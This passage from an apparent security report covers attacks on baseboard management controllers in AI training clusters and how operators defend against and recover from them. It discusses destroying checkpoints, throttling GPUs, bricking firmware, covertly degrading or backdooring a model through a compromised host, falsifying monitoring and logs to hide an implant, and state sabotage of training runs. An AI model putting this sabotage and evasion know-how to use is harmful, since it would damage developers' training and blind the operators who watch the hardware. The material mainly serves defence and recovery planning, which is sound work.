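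Restarting whole racks also takes longer than restarting a job. The waiting periods in NVIDIA's full restart procedure for a GB200 rack add up to at least 12 minutes, and the operator must then configure the switches and check the GPUs. An implant that shut the trays down after each restart would prolong the outage until the operator removed it.

Destroying the checkpoints would do much more damage than stopping the run. NVIDIA says a GB200 tray's local disks can hold temporary checkpoints, while the main copies usually go to shared storage. Wiping the local disks would lose little work if recent copies had already reached shared storage. But the training servers need permission to write to that storage, so an intruder who moved from a BMC to a host might be able to delete the main copies too. A separate backup that the hosts cannot change would limit the loss to the work done since the last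 backup.

A quieter attack would slow the training run. A B300's BMC can limit its GPUs' power, and in NVIDIA's sample output one GPU has an allowed range of 200 to 1,000 watts. Because the GPUs work in step, a low limit on one server could slow the rest. Moore also found that firmware from six makers lists commands that let an ordinary user account change power and temperature limits on AMD processors, though the devices may not allow this. No published test has slowed a training run through a BMC. The operator's monitoring would probably show one server running behind the others, unless the intruder falsified its readings.

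### Destroying the equipment

PMFault destroyed CPUs, not GPUs, and GPU boards have different power circuits. The HMC flaws might put an attacker in a better position to look for a similar weakness, but nobody has shown that one exists.

Corrupted firmware is a more realistic danger. A B300's BMC can send firmware to most of the server's components, and Eclypsium showed in 2018 that an attacker could use this route to stop an ordinary server from starting. NVIDIA's signature checks should block altered firmware, so an attacker would need to get past them or exploit the genuine firmware. The GPUs would survive, but repairing thousands of servers by hand might take weeks.

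Liquid cooling is another possible target. The GB200 cools its processors and GPUs with liquid, and NVIDIA's software monitors for leaks. False readings could delay the response to a real leak but would not cause one. To cause overheating, an attacker would probably also need to reach the building's cooling equipment, which usually has separate controls.

### Corrupting the results

An attack that quietly made the model worse could be more harmful than one that stopped the run, because the developer might spend months training it and then rely on it. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this through a BMC.

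Faulty hardware sometimes produces wrong results without an error message, a problem known as silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected stops to it. Those cases show that it happens in large runs and that engineers can catch at least some of it, but the count excludes any corruption that went unnoticed. None of the six cases involved an attack.

An attacker would have several possible routes:

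- **Changing voltages.** PMFault caused errors in a processor this way, but nobody has reported trying it on a GPU through a BMC.
- **Writing to memory.** Researchers have changed the memory of a running host through iLO 4. During training, however, most of the model is in the GPUs' own memory, which that work did not reach.
- **Taking over the host.** An intruder who controls the host can change the training program, the data or the checkpoints.

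Taking over the host is the most practical of these attacks because it requires no new discovery about GPU hardware. It also depends least on the BMC, since a dishonest employee or a stolen login could give the same access. Checks on the code and data would work against all three routes.

The attacker would also need to know what to change. Random errors tend to make training unstable, which engineers notice and fix by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Making a model slightly worse, or giving it a hidden behaviour, requires knowledge of the training process that a BMC does not provide. In NVIDIA's notices, "data tampering" means that an attacker could alter some data on the affected component. It does not imply that the data could be a model, so it is not evidence for this kind of sabotage.

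### Are AI data centres especially exposed?

Eclypsium and Binarly, which both sell firmware security, have warned that AI data centres are particularly exposed to attacks on BMCs. The claim is about both how easily an attacker can get in and how much harm they can do afterwards.

There are good reasons to expect greater harm in GPU servers. A GB200 rack has dozens of controllers on one network, operators buy the same model in large numbers, and one failed server can interrupt a job running on thousands. The equipment is also expensive and in short supply, so replacing it could take a long time.

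AI data centres have more to lose from a BMC attack, but there is much less evidence that attackers can get into them more easily, and nobody has shown that they are more likely to be attacked. Most of the flaws are in firmware that ordinary servers use too, and the internet scans did not measure AI clusters separately. New GPU servers generally have better roots of trust than the old iLO 4 and Supermicro machines that account for the worst known cases. Owners of GPU servers also have strong reasons to isolate the management network, though Lava found that at least one American company renting them out had left BMCs exposed. New hardware can have more flaws in its early firmware, as the GB200 and B300 notices suggest, but exploiting most of those flaws required administrator rights.

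### Who runs the cluster

The largest cloud companies design many of their own servers and often use OpenBMC. Their staff understand the firmware and can change it without waiting for a server maker. Some also require the system that manages a switch to be strictly separate from the system that runs it, which NVIDIA gives as a reason for putting a BMC in the GB200's switch trays. But because their servers are so uniform, an attacker who got onto the management network might be able to use one OpenBMC flaw on a very large number of them.

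In a rented cluster, the attacker could also be a customer with administrator rights on the host. Even if the provider has closed the internal channel to the BMC, its management software may give the customer another way to reach it. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, free software for setting up physical servers. Users allowed to deploy a server through Ironic could send commands to that server's BMC, which only system administrators should be able to do. Dmitry Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson found the flaw, and fixed versions are available.

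A customer training a model on rented servers also has to trust the provider to clean and update the BMCs, and usually can't check. An implant in an HMC could give a previous customer access to the next customer's GPUs, but nobody has published a test like Cloudborne for an HMC.

Chinese-built servers often use management firmware from H3C or Huawei. Moore's team confirmed 12 findings in H3C products, tied with Dell for the most of any maker, and nine in Huawei's. One of the Huawei flaws, rated high, is a built-in credential that gives administrator rights. These counts partly reflect where the team looked, and Moore does not connect them to particular AI servers. The team could not read the firmware of Huawei's older controllers because each board keeps the decryption key in a security chip. This hides flaws from independent researchers and may hide them from attackers too.

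A Chinese cluster with NVIDIA's HGX boards would have the same HMC flaws as an American one until its owner installed the patches. A cluster with Huawei's AI chips would not have those flaws, but there is much less public research on what its controllers can do.

### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to gaining a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would be provoked to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as hackers quietly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to physical attacks.

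None of those examples is specifically an attack on BMCs, but an attacker could use BMCs to carry out the earlier steps. An intelligence agency could try to place implants in a rival's controllers months in advance and leave them unused. If it reached enough servers, it could shut down a cluster at a chosen time, and do so again after the operator reinstalled the hosts. The iLOBleed attacks on Iranian organisations also combined hidden access with repeated damage, on a much smaller scale.

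This has serious weaknesses as a deterrent. If the operator had kept protected copies of its checkpoints, the attack would only delay the project. The delay would be short if the operator could clean the controllers quickly, but it might last months if the operator had to rewrite chips by hand or replace equipment. Covert degradation is not much better, because the attacks that are easiest to hide among normal failures also cause the least delay.

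Access to a cluster's BMCs is also hard to use as a deterrent because it depends on secrecy. A deterrent works only if the rival believes in it, but a government that proved it had access would prompt the operator to search for the implants and remove them. The rival might not believe a vaguer threat. A firmware update or hardware change could also remove the access without the government noticing until it tried to use it. Power lines and cooling plants are harder to hide or replace, which may be why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chose them as examples.

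## What prevents an attack, and how is a fleet recovered?

Operators can block most known attacks on BMCs with existing settings and hardware, but each defence leaves some attacks possible. The main official advice, which the NSA and CISA published in June 2023, is to use stronger passwords and settings, regular updates, firmware integrity checks and a separate virtual network for the controllers. Neal Ziring, the NSA's technical director for cybersecurity, said organisations frequently overlooked such defences.

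### A separate management network

An outsider has to reach the controller before attacking it. A separate management network would probably have stopped the ransomware attacks of 2018, in which criminals found iLO and IPMI interfaces on the public internet. It would also have kept most outsiders from exploiting CVE-2024-54085, the MegaRAC login bypass.

This advice is old. CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, an alert from 2013, told owners to limit IPMI to particular management addresses, preferably on a separate part of the network. Ten years later it became compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a binding directive from June 2023, covers management interfaces that are reachable from the internet and names iLO and iDRAC as examples. Within 14 days of learning about one, an agency must do at least one of two things:

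- make it reachable only from an internal network, ideally an isolated one;
- put it behind a separate system that checks everyone who tries to connect.

CISA prefers the second option, which suits controllers with weak logins because an attacker who bypassed the BMC's own login would still have to get past the separate check. The directive does not apply to private companies or to national security systems.

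Separating the management network does not stop an attacker who already controls one of the servers. Soler and Waisman went from a Dell host to its BMC and from there attacked an HP controller on the same management network. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network (VLAN) where possible, so that one compromised controller cannot reach the others. This is awkward in a large cluster because the usual VLAN standard allows only 4,094 networks. An operator with more servers than that would have to reuse VLAN numbers on separate switches or block traffic between switch ports.

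Moore also recommends a dedicated network port for the BMC, since a shared port can put the controller on the public internet without anyone noticing.

### Unique usernames and passwords

An intruder who reaches the controller then needs a login. A unique password for each controller would have protected the JungleSec victim who kept the factory password, and it limits the damage from a stolen password to one server.

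Moore advises owners to change the username on every device as well, because IPMI gives out a password hash only to an attacker who supplies a valid username. A long password also helps. At the guessing speed Lava estimated for Supermicro's factory passwords, eight GPUs would need about 39 billion years to try every 16-character password made of upper- and lower-case letters and digits.

Even a strong password doesn't stop a login bypass such as CVE-2024-54085. A random username helps less if the controller reveals its usernames, as NVIDIA's researchers found MegaRAC does. The software that manages a cluster needs every BMC's password, so an intruder who takes over the management server may get them all.

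### Turning IPMI off

Moore first recommends turning off IPMI over the network and using only Redfish, which he says avoids most routes of attack. This would have stopped JungleSec, if its victims were right about how the criminals got in. It also stops the controller from giving out password hashes.

That measure would not have stopped CVE-2024-54085, which is in the Redfish login. Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever*, from 2023, describes flaws that are also reachable through Redfish or from a compromised host. The 2017 iLO 4 flaw was in the controller's web server. Moore therefore suggests limiting Redfish to approved addresses too.

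### Closing the channel from the host

None of these measures does much to stop an intruder who already has administrator rights on the host, because many BMCs accept commands from the host without a password. Moore's second recommendation is to disable the channel that carries these commands on the controller and block the host drivers that use it. Blocking the drivers is the weaker measure, since an intruder with full control of the operating system could presumably load them again.

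Closing the channel between the host and the BMC would have prevented the iLO 4 attack in which a host administrator created a BMC account. However, the channel on iLO 4 kept working even after the owner disabled iLO, so the owner needs a setting that actually closes it. The connections behind Pantsdown are part of the ASPEED chip and need to be switched off separately. Moore notes that software on the BMC can later undo some of the chip's security settings, so an intruder who got into the BMC another way might be able to reopen those connections.

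Closing the channel can also interfere with normal maintenance. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* tells DGX H100 administrators to restart the BMC after an update by running an IPMI command on the host. An operator who had closed the channel would need to restart the BMC over the network instead.

### Installing updates in time

Settings cannot remove a flaw from the firmware, so owners also have to install updates. In June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, a new directive on how quickly federal agencies must do so. According to ExecutiveGov, it replaced the 2021 directive that had created the KEV catalog and set the urgency of a fix by four criteria:

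- whether the vulnerable device is reachable by the public;
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog;
- whether an attacker can fully automate the attack;
- how much control the attacker gains.

CyberScoop reported that an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also carry out a "forensic triage" to see whether anyone has broken in. But AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes a CISA official saying that three criteria are enough for the three-day deadline.

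A MegaRAC controller on the public internet with CVE-2024-54085 would meet at least three of the criteria, because the controller is exposed, the flaw is in the catalog, and exploiting it makes an attacker administrator. Agencies had three weeks to deal with that flaw in 2025 and would now have three days. The same controller on an isolated network would meet one fewer criterion and may qualify for a longer deadline.

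FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave cloud providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt rules that match the new approach.

A deadline helps little when the server's maker has not released a fix, as may have happened to Gigabyte's customers in spring 2025. The forensic triage is a sensible addition because an update does not necessarily remove an attacker who already has access. But many agencies will have no good way to examine a BMC.

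### Signed firmware and protection against downgrades

An intruder with administrator rights on a controller may then try to install altered firmware. Signature checks would have stopped the Cloudborne test and Eclypsium's 2018 bricking demonstration, which both used Supermicro controllers that accepted unsigned firmware. They would also have blocked two of the three routes that *PMFault* used to reach the voltage regulator.

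Researchers have bypassed these checks on some Supermicro controllers, and Gazet and colleagues showed that they can be bypassed on iLO 5 too. The checks also don't prevent downgrades, which Moore still listed in 2026 as a way to run code on both the BMC and the host.

The Amnpardaz employee warned in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* that iLO 5 owners have to turn on downgrade protection themselves, and Eclypsium advised them to do so. With it on, an owner cannot easily go back to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. For older HPE servers, which lack this protection, Hulshof recommended in *DIVD-2021-00039* keeping the controllers on a completely separate network.

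The US standards agency NIST has a broader standard for firmware, known as SP 800-193. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, wrote it mainly for the companies that make servers and their parts. Regenscheid's 2017 draft divides the work into three tasks:

- **Protection** keeps firmware and important settings from unauthorised change, for example by checking that an update is genuine.
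- **Detection** finds out when someone or something has corrupted them.
- **Recovery** restores them to a sound state.

The draft applies these tasks to GPUs and to service processors, including BMCs. It also covers settings, which matters because Moore made lasting changes to controllers through an altered settings file, without touching their firmware. That attack should be much harder on a controller that fully follows the guidelines.

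AMI explains that the standard has three levels. A "protected" server resists unauthorised changes but may not be able to repair itself, a "recoverable" server can detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" server does everything in the standard. A buyer should ask which level a server meets, since one that is only protected may need a technician to repair it after a successful attack.

### Checking the firmware from outside

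Malware on a BMC can falsify the firmware's version number, as iLOBleed did, so something outside the BMC has to read the firmware and report what it finds.

On NVIDIA's newer servers, a separate chip called an external root of trust does this. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the design for the GB200's switch trays. The BMC, the tray's processor, a programmable chip and the NVLink switch chips all have external roots of trust. Each part has two flash memories for its firmware, and its root of trust measures both by computing a digest of the contents. The root of trust also measures its own firmware.

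An operator can then request these measurements from another machine, a process called remote attestation:

1. The operator's machine sends the BMC a new random number.
2. The BMC passes the number to the root of trust.
3. The root of trust signs the number together with its measurements, using a private key that no other part of the server has.
4. The BMC sends the signed answer back.
5. The operator's machine checks the signature and NVIDIA's certificate for the key, then compares the measurements with the correct values.

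NVIDIA supplies those values, which NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* calls "Golden Measurements".

The BMC carries the messages in both directions, so a compromised BMC could block them. But it could not forge an answer without the private key, and it could not reuse an old one because the random number would be wrong. If a controller stops answering, the operator should treat that as a warning.

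This works only if the random number comes from outside the BMC. The switch tray also has a command-line method for collecting measurements, in which the BMC supplies the number if the operator does not. In that case, a compromised BMC might be able to present old measurements as new.

Other NVIDIA hardware has similar chips. NVIDIA lists an external root of trust for the BMC on its BlueField network cards. On Hopper GPU boards, the external chip starts first and checks firmware before the GPU's own security processor does, according to a post in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*.

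The largest cloud companies have worked on the same idea. Microsoft began Project Cerberus, a design for a dedicated security chip. According to the technical guide *Project Cerberus*, the chip checks all the firmware a server uses to start, including the BMC's, whereas Intel's Boot Guard checks only the host's. The design also specifies how the server should recover when a check fails.

The Open Compute Project, through which large data centre operators share hardware designs, has an attestation procedure much like NVIDIA's. It allows the server, its BMC or a trusted outside service to do the checking. It may be reasonable for a BMC to check a network card, but an outside service should check the BMC itself.

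### What attestation can miss

Remote attestation would very likely have exposed iLOBleed if iLO 4 had supported it. The altered modules would have changed the firmware measurement, whatever version number the web page displayed.

Attestation is less useful against an intruder who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running, because the firmware on the chip is unchanged and its measurement is still correct. Moore's altered settings file could also go undetected unless the root of trust measured the settings too. Old, vulnerable firmware is also genuine, so the operator needs to maintain a current list of acceptable versions.

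The measurement must also cover all the firmware. Attestation limited to the bootloader, like the start-up check on the Supermicro X13SEM-F, would have missed Binarly's altered kernel.

A TPM in the server is no substitute for other protections, because a BMC implant may escape the TPM's attestation, as SecurityWeek warns in its account of the NSA and CISA guidance.

### Finding an implant on an older server

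Without an external root of trust, the most dependable test is to open the server, read the BMC's flash chip with a separate device and compare the result with a clean copy. Nobody would do this routinely on thousands of machines, but an operator can examine a random sample. If a share *p* of the controllers has an implant, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

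If 1% of the controllers in a large fleet were infected, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one controller in 12,500 were infected, the chance would be about 2%. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread attack but would probably miss a targeted one.

According to Padvish's *What is iLO?*, Amnpardaz's scanner compares an iLO's firmware with a list of known good versions without requiring anyone to open the server. Because the scanner depends on old flaws, it may not work on a fully patched controller, so an owner who installs HPE's updates could lose the easiest way to check whether the updates worked.

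Other tests look for behaviour that does not match what the controller reports. iLOBleed's old login page was one such mismatch. Eclypsium's test for CVE-2024-54085 can reveal another, because the bypass should fail on a controller that reports a fixed version.

Records kept outside the BMC are useful too. NVIDIA advises operators to watch for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. An intruder can clear the BMC's own log, but not copies already on another machine. A compromised BMC also cannot easily hide its network traffic from the switch, which could reveal connections to other BMCs or an unfamiliar address. iLOBleed wrote false log entries, so traffic records are more trustworthy than anything the controller reports about itself.

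### Cleaning a compromised server

The order of repairs matters because the host and the BMC can reinfect each other. If the operator reinstalls the host first, an implant in the BMC can wipe or alter it again. If the operator cleans the BMC first, an intruder still on the host may be able to retake the BMC through the internal channel.

The safest approach is to disconnect the server from both networks and clean both parts before reconnecting it. The operator needs to:

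- keep a copy of the firmware and logs as evidence;
- write clean firmware to the BMC by a method that does not depend on the suspect code;
- discard the BMC's old settings instead of restoring them from a backup that may contain an implant;
- replace its accounts, passwords and encryption keys;
- reinstall the host and check its start-up firmware;
- fix the flaw or setting that let the intruder in.

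Writing the firmware is the slow part of recovery if someone has to open each server and attach a device to the chip. A protected backup image avoids most of this work, because the root of trust detects that the main copy is corrupt and replaces it with the backup.

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* shows that the DGX B200 keeps two copies each of its BMC firmware and its host start-up firmware. After an update, an administrator can copy the new version over the old one. The second copy helps if the first becomes corrupt, but it protects against an attacker only if code on the BMC cannot overwrite it with harmful firmware.

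### How long would 12,500 repairs take?

Nobody appears to have published repair times for a large fleet whose BMC firmware an attacker had destroyed, but we can estimate them roughly. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 host BMCs. If a technician needs 30 minutes to open a server, rewrite the chip and close the server, the job takes 6,250 hours of labor. Fifty people working eight-hour shifts would finish in about 16 days, or just over three weeks if they took weekends off.

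In a routine update described in NVIDIA's *Updating BMC EROT on the Motherboard Tray*, the firmware for a BMC's root of trust took nine seconds to install. Someone then has to disconnect all the server's power supplies for five to six minutes. The server was in working order, so these times help estimate the last step of a recovery from a backup image, but not how long it would take to rewrite a ruined chip.

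| Case | Work per server | Servers needing work | Total hours | Time for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians rewrite every chip | 30 minutes | 12,500 | 6,250 | 16 days |
| The server is hard to open, or the job needs two people | 1 hour | 12,500 | 12,500 | 31 days |
| The backup works, but someone must unplug each server | 6 minutes | 12,500 | 1,250 | 3 days |
| The backup works remotely on 95% of servers | 30 minutes | 625 | 313 | Less than a day |

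A protected backup could therefore shorten the repair from weeks to days or hours. The three-day estimate for unplugging the servers is cautious, since one person could disconnect several and wait for them together. Remotely switched power units would make this faster still, unless the attacker also controlled them.

These figures exclude the time needed to discover the attack, obtain clean firmware and test the method. The operator would also need 50 programming devices and people who knew how to use them. Some chips may hold data specific to one board, such as its network address, in which case technicians could not write an identical copy to every server.

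The operator could start using repaired servers before the whole cluster was finished, but would have to keep them on a separate network from those not yet repaired. If the work proceeded steadily, half the servers would be ready after about eight days.

### More controllers, or too few parts

A cluster of GB200 racks would take longer to repair by hand because each compute tray has only four GPUs. The 100,000 GPUs would need 25,000 trays, and rewriting one BMC on each would take the same 50 people 31 days. Rewriting all 81 BMCs and HMCs in each rack, about 112,500 controllers in total, would take them 141 days. An attack is unlikely to ruin all of these controllers because they run different firmware on different kinds of hardware.

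If the controllers still work, the operator can avoid this. NVIDIA describes a central tool that sends signed firmware to the GB200's trays, which then need a power cycle. The tool is suitable for closing a flaw across the cluster, but a BMC with a hidden implant might fake the update, so the operator should confirm the result by attestation.

When an attack destroys hardware, the supply of spare parts limits how fast the fleet recovers. Suppose 5% of the 12,500 servers, or 625, need a new motherboard. If the operator has 125 boards in stock and receives 50 a week, the last ones arrive after ten weeks, and hiring more technicians would not shorten that delay. But the other 95% of the servers, plus the 125 that get a board from stock, could be running after about 16 days.

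More generally, the repair takes roughly as long as the slower of the two processes:

$$\text{days} \approx \max\left(\frac{N t}{w h},\ \frac{fN - S}{r}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of servers, *t* is the hours of work on each, *w* is the number of technicians, and *h* is the hours each technician works per day. *f* is the share of servers that need a new part, *S* is the number of spares in stock, and *r* is the number of spares that arrive each day.

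When a server's BMC is on a plug-in card, a technician could swap the card and leave the slower work of rewriting its chip to someone at a bench. If a swap took ten minutes, 50 people could finish 12,500 servers in a little over five working days. The operator would not need 12,500 spare cards, because cleaned cards could go into the next servers, but it would need enough people at the bench to keep up.
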